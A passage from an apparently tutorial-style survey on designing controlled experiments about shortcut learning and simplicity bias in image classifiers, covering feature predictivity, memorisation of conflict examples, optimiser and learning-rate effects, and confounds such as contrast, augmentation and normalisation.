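| Colour of the object | Same outline, but different input channels | Every shape appears in every colour in training |
| Pixel or patch in a blank margin | None | The cue survives any random cropping |
| Textured background | Edges may be harder to see | Accuracy with randomly assigned textures |
| Corruption | Loss of detail, which varies by type | Accuracy for each type of corruption |
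| Transferred style | Outline may be distorted | Share of answers that match neither feature |
| Separate object | None if the objects don't overlap | Result after exchanging the two objects' roles |

Where both designs are possible, the designer can test the same two features in each. For example, a digit can go beside a photograph or on top of it, as in Hidayat's images. If a network relies on the digit only when it is on top, the reason may be that the digit hides part of the photograph. If the network relies on the digit in both designs, hidden pixels can't be the whole explanation.

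## Choosing the correlation, the label noise and the number of examples

The designer must also choose how often each feature agrees with the label and how many examples to use. These settings determine how to interpret a network's preference for one feature. A network that relies on the digit loses no training accuracy if the digit always agrees with the label, but it loses some if the vehicle agrees more often.

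### What a preference means at each setting

| Predictivities | Optimal answer on a conflict example | What following the shortcut shows |
|---|---|---|
| Both 100% | The training data don't determine one | A preference, which is an error only if the shortcut's link will break |
| Core 100%, shortcut lower | Always the core feature's class | Too much reliance, even by the standard of the training data |
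| Equal, below 100% | Either class, with 50% confidence | A preference that doesn't lower accuracy |
| Shortcut higher than core, as in the original Colored MNIST | The shortcut's class | Correct use of the training data |

When both features predict the label perfectly, we can call the network's choice a mistake only if we assume something about deployment, such as that the digits will be random there. This setting is still useful for measuring which feature a training procedure favours. Features that are equally predictive but imperfect also work for this, and the training set then includes examples where the two conflict.

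The best setting for showing that a preference for the shortcut does harm is one where the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut does so imperfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that many standard tasks are meant to be like this. For example, a bird's body determines its species whatever the background. The shortcut then adds no information beyond the core feature, so the optimal classifier ignores it.

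The predictivities in the table should be those a network can actually reach, as measured by single-feature controls.

### The optimal answer when two features conflict

Suppose the digit agrees with the label 95% of the time and the vehicle 90%, with independent errors and two equally common classes. When the digit and vehicle indicate different classes, the odds in favor of the digit's class are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or 19 to 9, so the optimal classifier chooses that class with about 68% confidence.

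Adding scores is easier when there are several independent features. A feature with predictivity p contributes ln(p/(1 − p)) to its class, the same score that Qiu and colleagues derive for a single shortcut. The digit contributes 2.94 and the vehicle 2.20. Two independent features at 90% would together contribute 4.39, so if the digit indicated one class and both of them indicated the other, the prediction would follow them with 81% confidence.

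If the two features' errors tend to occur together, the odds in a conflict become (0.10 − q) to (0.05 − q), where q is the share of examples on which both features are wrong.

| Both features wrong | Conflict examples | Confidence in the digit's class in a conflict | Confidence when the features agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 0.5% (independent errors) | 14% | 67.9% | 99.4% |
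| 3% | 9% | 77.8% | 96.7% |
| 5% (the vehicle is wrong whenever the digit is) | 5% | 100% | 94.7% |

In the last row, the digit is more likely to indicate the correct label when the vehicle disagrees with it, because the vehicle is never right when the digit is wrong. The Gaussian data of Hermann and colleagues show a milder version of this effect. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.90, the within-class correlation of 0.6 lowers the shortcut's optimal weight from 81% to 40% of the core feature's weight. But when two features are equally predictive, a conflict between them favors neither label, however their errors are correlated.

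Adding label noise can easily create shared errors by accident. Suppose the vehicle always matches the original label and the digit matches it 90% of the time. If the designer then reverses 10% of the labels at random, the vehicle's predictivity falls to 90% and the digit's to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. When the two disagree, the vehicle is right 90% of the time. If the errors were independent and the predictivities the same, it would be right only 66% of the time.

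If both features match the original label perfectly, reversing 10% of the labels gives each feature a predictivity of 90% but creates no conflict examples. If the features had the same predictivities but their errors were independent, they would conflict in 18% of the examples. The designer should therefore publish how many examples have a label that matches both features, only the digit, only the vehicle, or neither.

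### Conflict examples as a number and a percentage

A version of the digit-and-vehicle images used by Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, has these training counts:

| | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| **Digit 0** | 3,592 | 398 |
| **Digit 1** | 398 | 3,592 |

The vehicle determines the label, and the digit agrees with the label in 7,184 of the 7,980 images (90%), leaving 796 conflict examples. A training set one tenth as large with the same percentage of agreement would have only about 80 conflict examples. So would a set of the original size in which the digit agrees with the label 99% of the time.

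The same percentage can also mean different numbers of examples in different classes. In the Waterbirds training set, about 5% of each kind of bird appears on the unusual background, which is 184 landbirds on water but only 56 waterbirds on land.

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the 7,980 joined images scored 88.8% on average and 78.6% in its worst cell. Each cell has only 490 test images, so the worst-cell score has a margin of about 3.6 points either way from sampling error alone. The result is also weak evidence about networks that start from random weights, because Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks were much less sensitive to the digits, even at high correlations.

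### How a network can memorise the exceptions

A large network can memorise a few hundred images. It could classify most of the training set by the digit and use incidental details, such as a reflection on one truck, to get the 796 exceptions right. It would then reach 100% training accuracy but fail on new conflict examples. Since it already fits every training image, the loss would do little to make it learn what trucks look like.

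To isolate this effect in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) used a core feature that always predicted the label and a shortcut that predicted it 90% of the time but was easier to learn. When the inputs contained nothing else, the model used the shortcut at first and later switched to the core feature. When each example also had its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorise the examples where the shortcut failed, and kept relying on the shortcut.

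Even a small model can fit every training example and still rely on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples, about 100 of them conflict examples. One input was a perfect core feature, one was a shortcut multiplied by 10, and the other 298 were noise. Training accuracy reached 100%, but after 50,000 passes through the data, accuracy was still below 40% on a test set where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. The model got about 90% of new congruent examples right and about 30% of new conflict examples.

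Their proof also explains why the number of conflict examples matters. A linear model can memorise k exceptions by adding up their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, and using the sum as weights. With 298 noise inputs, this raises the correct score on each memorised example by about 298 units. On any other example, it shifts the score randomly, typically by √(298k), which is about 55 units for 10 exceptions and 173 for 100. Memorising more exceptions therefore interferes more with the other predictions, even if the exceptions are 10% of the training set in both cases.

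Lim and colleagues also find that variation between examples matters for linear networks trained with squared error. In a simplified case, the weight on a group's typical direction is π/(σ² + π), where π is the group's share of the data and σ² is the variance within groups. If σ² is 1, a group with 45% of the data has a weight of 0.31 and a group with 5% has a weight of 0.05, a ratio of about 6.5. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the group shares hardly matter. A designer who changes the correlation in very uniform data may therefore see little effect on the trained network.

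Memorisation can also lead a network to rely on the shortcut when the core feature is no more complex. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) compare how many examples a network would have to memorise if it used the shortcut or the core feature. In their simulation of 3,000 examples, the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the noisy core feature could predict the label about 84% of the time. A network would therefore have to memorise 300 exceptions if it used the shortcut and about 480 if it used the core feature. They suggest that large models favour the feature that requires less memorisation.

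Their results fit this explanation. They weighted the training loss so that all four groups counted equally, which made the shortcut useless as a general rule. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were the same size, a model using the shortcut would have had to memorise 1,500 examples, and large models did better than small ones.

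The same comparison helps with the 7,980 joined images. A network that followed the digit would have to memorise 796 exceptions. One that followed the vehicle would have to memorise only about 370 if it could recognise 95.4% of the vehicles, as GoogLeNet did. Following the vehicle would then require less memorisation, so a network that still followed the digit would be better evidence of simplicity bias. If the digit were right 99% of the time, following the digit would require less memorisation, with about 80 exceptions compared with 370 for the vehicle.

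*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) found that larger models were more robust when the core feature had a complicated boundary and the task's difficulty stayed fixed. Extra capacity may help a network both memorise exceptions and learn such a boundary. A larger network therefore does not always rely more on the shortcut, and the designer should test more than one size.

Ordinary networks also show some evidence of memorisation. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The network's accuracy on landbirds over water was 47.8% in training and 35.7% in testing, and on waterbirds over land it was 69.6% and 57.0%. For birds on their usual backgrounds, the gap between training and test accuracy was less than 1.5 points.

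Switching off up to three of the network's channels changed training accuracy on the unusual combinations by as much as 12 points, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable. This suggests that a few channels helped the network memorise particular training images. But 12 points is only 22 of the 184 landbirds, and the network misclassified more than half of them even in training, so memorisation explains only part of its behaviour.

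Designers can check for memorisation by reporting accuracy separately on conflict examples from the training set and on new ones. High accuracy on the training examples and low accuracy on the new ones is the clearest sign of it. If the program can generate unlimited data, they can also train on new examples at every step, which leaves nothing to memorise. Qiu and colleagues' networks learned the core parity from such data, but did much worse at high correlations when trained on a fixed set of 40,000 strings.

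With photographs, the designer can instead remove congruent examples until all four cells are the same size. This leaves 4 × 398 = 1,592 of the joined images. If the same network learns the vehicles from these, a shortage of photographs can't explain why it failed to learn them from all 7,980. Sagawa and colleagues used this kind of balancing on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. A large network trained on the balanced subset, 3.4% of the data, had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with more than 60% for large networks trained on all the data with a weighted loss.

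### A prediction of when the preference will change

A larger training set can change which feature a network uses, even if every percentage stays the same. Marty and colleagues predict the change by treating learning as compression. They assume that a network chooses the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, estimated by prequential coding. N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is how many more bits per label the rule needs, on average, than the best possible predictor. L(p) is counted only once, so it matters less as N grows.

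A complex rule replaces a simple one when its savings on the labels cover its extra description cost:

N = (L_complex − L_simple)/(D_simple − D_complex).

In the invented example used earlier to explain prequential coding, the digit had a description length of 37 bits and the vehicle 1,331 bits. The final vehicle network needed 0.2 bits per label. If the digit is right 90% of the time, a rule based on it needs 0.47 bits per label, so the vehicle needs 0.27 bits fewer. The crossover is at (1,331 − 37)/0.27, or about 4,800 examples. The table repeats the calculation for other predictivities, keeping the description lengths fixed for simplicity.

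| Digit's predictivity | Bits per label using the digit | Saving from using the vehicle | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.52 | About 2,500 examples |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.27 | About 4,800 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.09 | About 15,000 |
| 99% | 0.08 | None | Never |

With 8,000 examples, this network should use the vehicle when the digit is 90% predictive and the digit when it is 95% predictive. An experiment at only one of these settings would not show this change.

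Marty and colleagues tested the theory on their coloured digits with watermarks. They generate each image as follows:

1. Label a handwritten digit by whether it is below 5, then reverse the label with a chosen probability.
2. Assign the image to one of two environments. In one, label 0 is green and label 1 is red. In the other, the colours are swapped.
3. Colour the digit using the rule for its environment.
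4. Draw a watermark from that environment's bank of K random patterns and put it in the last column of pixels.

The share of images in each environment determines how well colour predicts the label. The watermark alone carries no information about the label when the environments are balanced, but it identifies the environment and therefore which colour rule applies. A network that uses both the watermark and the colour can predict every label, including the reversed ones, but it has to learn which environment each of the 2K patterns belongs to.

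| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | 100% predictive | 85% |
| Colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Watermark and colour together | No watermark | 100%, with K = 50 |
| Predicted change as N grows | From colour to shape | From shape to watermark and colour |

They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on training sets of different sizes. To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed transition was the training set size at which shuffling one feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

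As the training set grew, the networks changed features in the predicted order. In scenario A, they switched from the colour to the digit's shape. In scenario B, they relied most on shape at intermediate sizes, then switched from it to the watermark and colour. More data therefore made the networks more robust in scenario A but less robust in scenario B, where the watermarks would not help in a new environment.

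Changing the settings also moved the transitions as predicted. Making the colour less predictive in scenario A caused an earlier switch to shape, and making the shape less predictive in scenario B caused an earlier switch to the watermarks. Larger watermark banks delayed that switch. A figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the text and formula both imply a delay. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed transition sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

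That is a strong result, but a correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes were right. If every prediction were half the true size, the correlation would still be 1. The plot against the line of equality is more informative, and its points lie close to the line. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both features near the transition. The theory also covers only rules that use separate sets of features, so it leaves out rules that combine a partly learned shape with some use of colour.

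The description lengths come from the same kind of network trained on one feature at a time. The experiment therefore tests whether how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it uses when both are available, but only for small fully connected networks.

Noisy LMS-7, the slab dataset in which networks kept using a coordinate that was only 95% predictive, could be a harder test. The linear coordinate is uninformative in one tenth of its examples, so a rule based on that coordinate needs an average of 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 training examples. If describing the slab rule takes fewer than 4,000 extra bits, the theory predicts that the networks would use the slabs, but they did not. Prequential coding on the slabs alone would show how many extra bits the slab rule takes.

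### Sweeping the correlation and the sample size

A designer can look for these changes by training networks over a grid of settings:

1. Choose several shortcut predictivities, such as 50%, 80%, 90%, 95%, 99% and 100%, and keep the core feature's predictivity fixed.
2. Choose at least five training set sizes, each about twice the last. For two-class joined images, these could run from 500 to 8,000.
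3. Train several networks at each combination, with different starting weights and the same stopping rule. Check that the larger sets get enough training steps, since a fixed number of steps held back transformers on parities.
4. Train single-feature controls at each size, to find out when the core feature becomes learnable.
5. Measure how often each network follows the shortcut on new conflict examples, and record its accuracy on the training conflict examples.
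6. Plot the results against training set size, with one curve for each predictivity, and mark what the optimal classifier would do.

The grid should have more points at high correlations. Qiu and colleagues found that the shortcut had little effect on how long a network took to learn the core feature until the shortcut's predictivity reached about 80%. Above that level, the learning time rose sharply, as expected from the slowdown factor described earlier.

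The correlation at which the shortcut takes over also depends on how easy the shortcut is to learn. According to the analysis in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network learns the shortcut first if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where α is the share of examples in which the two features agree, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and core features. If the shortcut is twice as strong as the core feature, the network learns it first when α is above 75%. If it is only 1.2 times as strong, α must be above about 92%. A threshold found with bright digits may therefore not apply to faint ones.

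The grid can also help separate the effect of the percentage from the effect of the number of conflict examples. A set of 4,000 images with a 90% predictive digit and a set of 8,000 with a 95% predictive digit both contain 400 conflict examples. If networks rely more on the digit in the larger set, the number of conflict examples can't be the reason. The larger set also has more photographs to learn the vehicle from, which should make networks rely less on the digit.

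Comparisons between training methods also need a sweep. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser, on digits with a shortcut pixel. SGD reached higher accuracy on the digits when the pixel was faint, and Muon did when it was bright. According to the paper, SGD concentrates on the dominant feature, which is the digit in the first case and the pixel in the second, while Muon learns both at once. The useful result is the pixel intensity at which the two accuracy curves cross, reported with the variation between runs.

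## Other explanations for an apparent preference, and their controls

A network may follow the digit on almost every conflict example throughout such a sweep for reasons other than the digit's simplicity. The photographs may have been too hard to learn from the data available, the digits may have been brighter, or a low learning rate may have kept the network relying on the first feature it found. The designer can test each explanation by changing the data or the training in the way that should remove the preference if that explanation is right, then training again.

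### The complex feature was out of reach

A network can't use the vehicles if it had too few photographs or too little training to learn them. A single-feature control tests for this, provided that it differs from the main experiment only in what the digit reveals about the label:

1. Keep the joined images, but give each photograph a digit drawn at random. The network then has to learn to disregard the digit, which it wouldn't have to do if the designer simply cut the digit off.
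2. Keep the same photographs, architecture, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and augmentation.
3. Record accuracy on new photographs throughout training, not only at the end.
4. Make a matching control for the digit by drawing the photographs at random instead.

The record in step 3 matters because a stopping rule based on the loss, like the one used in 2020, may end the main run long before the control run. In that case, the control's high final accuracy shows that the network could learn the vehicles eventually, but not that it could learn them before the main run ended. If the control's accuracy was still near 50% at the point in training where the main run stopped, early stopping could explain the result. The designer can then continue the main run for as long as the control and see whether the preference lasts.

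The control also shows what predictivity the network can reach in practice. In the joined images of Vasudeva and colleagues, the digit's predictivity is 95%, and the 2020 control reached 95.4% accuracy on vehicles. Such close figures don't justify ignoring the vehicles, but they make the preference less surprising than the nominal figures suggest. Lowering the digit's predictivity until it is clearly below the control's accuracy would fix this.

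### The simple feature was larger, brighter or more regular

The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel value it multiplies, so doubling a digit's contrast doubles each update to the weights applied to its pixels. Those weights also multiply inputs that are twice as large, so each step changes the output four times as much. Giving the cue four times the area at the same contrast, or repeating it in four places, has about the same effect. This may partly explain why Wolff and Wolff (2022) found that networks preferred the larger of two objects, and why Hermann and colleagues found the same with circles and squares.

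Regularity also matters. Handwritten 0s look much alike and always appear in the same place, so the network's updates from them mostly add up. Trucks vary in colour, angle and background, so much of what the network learns from one truck conflicts with what it learns from the next. Over n examples, the consistent part of the updates grows in proportion to n and the random part in proportion to √n. A feature with half the signal-to-noise ratio of another therefore needs about four times as many examples to stand out equally well.

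One of these explanations is probably at work if reliance changes when the designer makes the digit fainter, smaller or less regular in position but keeps the rule linking it to the label. To match contrast, the designer can measure the pixel variance in each half and scale the digits until the variances agree. To vary position, the designer can shift each digit at random within its half, although the usual padding leaves room for only two pixels in each direction. If the two cues are of the same kind, such as two coloured shapes, the designer only needs to swap their roles.

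Designers shouldn't keep adjusting the digits until networks learn both features equally fast. Speed of learning is one of the measures of simplicity discussed earlier, so matching it could remove the difference under study. Contrast, area and position are safer to match because they can change while the rule stays the same. If the preference disappears after matching, the network was relying on the more available feature, which is a real finding but not evidence of a preference for simple rules.

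### Processing marked the class or removed a cue

**Padding.** In the original digit-and-vehicle images, both digits have the same black border, so the border can't reveal the class. If the designer took one class from a set of 28-pixel images and the other from a set of 32-pixel images, the network could classify every image by its border.

**Normalisation.** Subtracting each image's average brightness is common, but in a joined image it carries information from one half to the other. Suppose the digit half averages 0.14 for a 0 and 0.06 for a 1, and the photographs average 0.5. Subtraction lowers the photograph's pixels by 0.32 beside a 0 and by 0.28 beside a 1. The photograph then carries a trace of the digit, which remains if the digits are swapped afterwards. The designer should subtract the same constants from every image and make any swaps before other processing.

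To check for such marks, the designer can draw both the digits and the photographs at random, process them exactly as in the main experiment, and train a network to predict the label. Its accuracy on new images should be 50%. A higher score means that some processing step depends on the label.

**Augmentation.** Random changes to training images can weaken one cue more than the other. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds four pixels of padding on each side and then crops a random 32 × 32 window. A bright pixel in the first column of the original image stays inside the window in five of the nine horizontal positions. In a two-class task, a pixel that always gives the label in the stored images therefore predicts it only 5/9 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 78% of the time in the images the network receives. Random changes of hue can likewise make colour less predictive in Colored MNIST, and a network trained this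 way may use shape for that reason.

The designer should measure predictivity after augmentation and repeat the experiment without augmentation. In joined images, it is best to augment each half separately before stacking the halves.

**Reused images.** If the same truck photograph appears in both the training and test sets, a network may classify it correctly from memory, which makes the vehicles look more important than they are. Using a few photographs many times in training has the opposite effect, because the network sees too little variety to learn what trucks have in common. Comparing old and new conflict examples, as described earlier, can reveal memorisation. Numbering every source image and storing the numbers with each joined image makes overlaps easy to find.

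**A single pair of classes.** A 0 usually has more ink than a 1. If the photographs in one class also tend to be brighter, overall brightness may predict the label better than either half does alone. Reversing the pairs, so that 0 goes with trucks and 1 with cars, would expose this. Shah and colleagues used three sets of classes, all with easy digits and harder photographs. Using similar digits, such as 4 and 9, would test whether the result depends on the large gap in difficulty. The designer should report each pair separately, because an average of 50% could come from one pair at 0% and another at 100%.

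### Adam compared with SGD

The main theoretical argument that the optimiser matters comes from Vasudeva and colleagues. In their simplest dataset, the negative class forms one cluster on the left, and the positive class forms two on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the optimal boundary bends around the negative cluster. The horizontal coordinate is the simple feature, and the vertical coordinate is like a 3-slab, with the positive class on both sides of the negative class.

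In the earlier proof for the LSN dataset, the first SGD step changed a typical linear weight about 25 times as much as the slab weight. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. If the gradients are steady, every weight changes by about the learning rate at each step, however small its gradient. The slab weight can then change as fast as the linear one.

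Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns a straight decision boundary, while a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient learns one that bends. The proofs assume two input coordinates, unlimited data and a linear loss. In simulations with finite data and the ordinary loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

Shah and colleagues found no difference between Adam and SGD on their slab data, possibly because they rotated their inputs. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, which helps a weak feature that has its own input coordinate. After a random rotation, every coordinate mixes the linear feature with the slabs, so no weight acts on a slab alone. Rotating Vasudeva and colleagues' data the same way would test this explanation.

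In their experiment with joined images, they trained two residual networks from random starting weights, with five seeds each, for up to 500 passes through the data. The table gives accuracy in the worst of the four cells, before and after they retrained the last layer on balanced data.

| Network | Digit's predictivity | SGD | SGD, last layer retrained | Adam | Adam, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
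| ResNet-18 | 95% | 0.81% | 71.04% | 14.17% | 84.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 0.00% | 60.42% | 0.20% | 71.37% |
| ResNet-34 | 95% | 0.24% | 59.25% | 9.60% | 82.68% |
| ResNet-34 | 99% | 0.16% | 47.60% | 0.08% | 69.11% |

Networks trained with Adam represented the vehicles better in all four settings. Their answers reflected this only when the digit was 95% predictive, and then only weakly. At 99%, networks trained with the two optimisers gave almost the same answers.

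Vasudeva and colleagues also replaced the digits with black pixels. At 95%, ResNet-18's worst-cell accuracy was 1.66% with SGD and 20.63% with Adam. Both are far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the networks put most of the half-blank images in the same class. Like scores on other unfamiliar inputs, these don't measure how well the networks could recognise vehicles.

The larger problem with the comparison is the learning rate. The paper gives a single initial rate for each optimiser on these images, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. Shah and colleagues had used 0.05 for SGD. If a higher rate makes SGD rely less on the digit, as the experiments in the next part suggest, then some or all of Adam's advantage could come from training SGD at too low a rate.

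Vasudeva and colleagues made a fairer comparison of SGD and Adam on staircase features by trying several learning rates for each optimiser and keeping the best. The core feature had eight steps, and the shortcut was a single bit that agreed with it 90% of the time. At similar training losses, test accuracy was 89.58% with SGD and 97.87% with Adam. But these accuracies come from the starting weights that gave the largest gap. With three other choices of starting weights, the gap was between 1.7 and 3.1 points. Adam still did better each time, so the optimiser probably has some effect of its own, though a smaller one than the main result suggests.

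In another experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues put a red 2 × 2 patch in the corner of every handwritten 0 and a green one in the corner of every 1 or 2, so the colour always predicted the label. They then swapped the colours at test time. A network that followed only the patch would have scored 0%, but a network with one hidden layer scored 66.6% after training with SGD and 86% with Adam.

The digits in this task are also easy to separate, so this result doesn't clearly contradict extreme simplicity bias. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, and the Adam network did so on 84%. Together, these figures imply that the linear model's accuracy was about 70% to 71%, so even a linear model mostly followed the digits. The patch was also very small. The experiment shows that a perfectly predictive cue doesn't always dominate, but it doesn't test a simple feature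 against a much more complex one.

### The learning rate

Barsbey and colleagues trained networks at many learning rates and tested them on images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. One of their datasets, Double MNIST, puts two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit always gives the label, and the right one agrees with it in 97.5% of the training images. Both features are digits, so they hardly differ in complexity, but one is brighter and therefore more available. The paper's text describes the right digit as brighter, while a figure caption appears to describe the left one that way, so it would be safer to test both versions when rebuilding the set.

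The moon-and-star set follows Geirhos and colleagues. The object's shape determines the label, and its position agrees with the label 90% of the time. In the ten-class joined images, the photograph determines the label, and the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time. The table shows the lowest and highest average test accuracy over the range of learning rates.

| Dataset and network | Learning rates | Following only the shortcut | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
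|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.1 | 10% | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 10% | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Double MNIST, fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 10% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Moons and stars, fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 50% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Parity, fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 50% | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Joined images, ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 10% | 26.2% | 47.5% |

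Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. Almost all of these networks trained until they classified every training example correctly, so slow learning can't explain the low scores. In a check on Colored MNIST, training for longer, until the loss was below 0.00001, also made very little difference.

Assuming the networks got every congruent example right, the formula given earlier converts their scores on the joined images to about 18% and 42% accuracy on conflict examples. That difference is larger than the gap between Adam and SGD in the two-class experiment. The tasks differ, but the learning rate alone could produce a gap of that size. The best network's 42% is also far below the roughly 90% that a similar network reaches on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

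Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut, so its confident mistakes on the conflict examples come to dominate the loss. Suppose a batch has 90 congruent and 10 conflict examples, and a network that follows the digit gives each a logit of 1 in the digit's favour. With cross-entropy loss, each conflict example has a loss of 1.31 and each congruent one 0.31, so the conflict examples contribute 32% of the total. If the logits grow to 5, the losses become 5.01 and 0.007, and the conflict examples contribute almost 99%. The next updates therefore push the network away from the digit. The researchers suggest that with small steps, the network can keep using the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

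In ResNet-18 runs by Barsbey and colleagues, the peak share of the loss from conflict examples correlated strongly with final accuracy. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a higher learning rate changes many other things. A stronger test would keep the learning rate high but stop the logits from growing. The team saw the same pattern on Colored MNIST when it cut the learning rate to a tenth after 1,000 steps, so much of the effect seems to arise early in training.

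Momentum and batch size also have this effect, not only the learning rate. On the joined images, changing only the momentum gave accuracies from 25.9% to 46.4%, and changing only the batch size gave 26.0% to 46.2%. Momentum adds up past gradients, so a momentum of 0.99 can make steps up to 100 times larger at the same learning rate. A designer therefore has to report the learning rate, momentum and batch size together. The effect also depends on the network. The accuracy of a fully connected network trained on joined images with 25% conflict examples stayed between 35.2% and 35.4%, although this test covered only learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01.

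### Starting weights and pretraining

Random starting weights can also determine which feature a network learns. If ten networks with different seeds all follow the digit, the share of seeds that would give some other result could still be as high as 26%, the upper 95% confidence limit. With three networks, the limit is 63%. The designer should show every run, because an average can hide a few networks that behave differently.

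A network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on many images of cars and trucks, so the vehicles may be much easier for it to use. Experiments with cats and dogs by Lim and colleagues show how far pretraining can change a result. To measure the effect of the joined images themselves, the designer should start from random weights and report results from a pretrained network separately.

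### Ensembles and adversarial training

If the preference came from bad luck in individual runs, averaging several networks should weaken it. Shah and colleagues averaged the predictions of independently trained networks on their datasets. This helped somewhat, but the combined model still relied only on the simplest feature. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between networks, but none of these networks used the complex features. Averaging helped much more on Hidayat's images of digits on photographs, which suggests that the errors of those networks were less similar.

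Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered, within a set limit, to cause as many errors as possible. It might seem more likely to work because a boundary that uses all the coordinates of the slab data can lie much farther from the examples, so learning the slabs would help the network resist larger changes.

According to Shah and colleagues, adversarial training moved the boundary somewhat farther from the data, but the networks gained this robustness by combining simple features and remained insensitive to all the complex ones. As a result, they were less robust than they could have been. These results make it less likely that the preference in the 2020 experiments came from chance in individual runs or from the ordinary training objective. But they cover only that paper's datasets, so they don't show that ensembles and adversarial training fail in general.

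### Blocking the directions a network has used

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* changes the training more drastically. Its training in rounds, mentioned earlier, works as follows:

1. Train a small fully connected network on the digit-and-vehicle images in the usual way.
2. Split each layer's weight matrix into its singular directions, which are pairs of input and output patterns ranked by how strongly the layer connects them.
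3. Store the three leading input directions of each layer, except the last layer.
4. Start again from random weights. At every step, remove the part of the weights and gradients that lies along any stored direction: G′ = G(I − VVᵀ), where G is the gradient and the columns of V are the stored directions.
5. Repeat for up to 50 rounds, adding three directions per layer each time.

The network had four layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer, and was trained with Adam. In the first round, the two leading directions in its first layer detected digits. In later rounds, the network picked out finer and finer curves in the digits, and the photographs gradually began to matter.

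The thesis tests each network by swapping the digit's class in one test and the vehicle's class in another, with the label unchanged. In early rounds, nearly all the errors came from swapping the digits, and in late rounds most came from swapping the vehicles. With two classes, both tests produce the same kinds of conflict image but score them in opposite ways, so the two error rates should add up to about 100%, and both measure how often the network follows the digit.

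The blocked networks still preferred simple features, but the procedure had made the digits so hard to read that the vehicles became the easier option. The thesis says the method eventually destroys the signal from the digits. It also says validation error rose because the networks came to rely on the more complex photographs, although a figure caption says the error fell.

There is little evidence that the late networks recognised vehicles well. A linear probe on their middle layers, combining five networks, told cars from trucks with 69.3% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for early rounds. The spread for the late networks was 3.9 points, almost as large as the 4.2-point difference. A linear model using only the photographs' pixels reached 68.9% in 2020, so the late networks may have used information available almost directly from the pixels.

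Two simpler changes didn't make the networks use the vehicles. The first was removing earlier directions from the whole gradient as one long vector, instead of layer by layer. The second was training with the Muon optimiser, which gives more weight to less prominent directions.

### Where exclusive reliance holds

The 2020 claim was strongest for data in which both features always predict the label, and most later results don't contradict it for such data. The first round in the 2026 thesis reproduced that result with Adam. The joined images in the two 2025 studies included conflict examples, which the original data did not, so learning the photographs could reduce the training errors caused by relying on the digits alone. Barsbey and colleagues' explanation also depends on conflict examples, because following a digit that is always right never leads to a confident mistake in training.

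In Noisy LMS-7, the slab dataset with an imperfect linear coordinate, Shah and colleagues searched over learning rates and the networks still ignored the slabs. This may not be a real exception, because the uninformative examples lie close to zero on the linear coordinate. A network that relies on this coordinate is likely to be unsure about them rather than confidently wrong, so a higher learning rate would have less effect. Reversing the sign of the coordinate in some examples would create confident mistakes and show whether the learning rate then matters.

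The later studies limit the claim in other ways. The coloured patch shows that networks can rely on another easy feature instead of a perfectly predictive cue if the cue is small enough. Retraining the last layer recovers information about the vehicles that the networks' outputs hardly reflect. Once the data contain enough exceptions, how much networks rely on the shortcut depends on the optimiser, step size and architecture. "Exclusive reliance" therefore reasonably describes the outputs of networks trained in the ordinary way on perfectly correlated joined images, but not everything those networks have learned or neural networks in general.

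### A control plan for digits and photographs

Suppose a designer wants to show that a ResNet-18 relies too much on the digit because the digit is simpler. The training set has 8,000 photographs of cars and trucks. The vehicle always matches the label and the digit matches it 90% of the time, leaving 800 conflict examples. The designer keeps 2,000 other photographs for validation and uses the 2,000 official test photographs for the final measurements. All networks start from random weights and train for the same number of steps.

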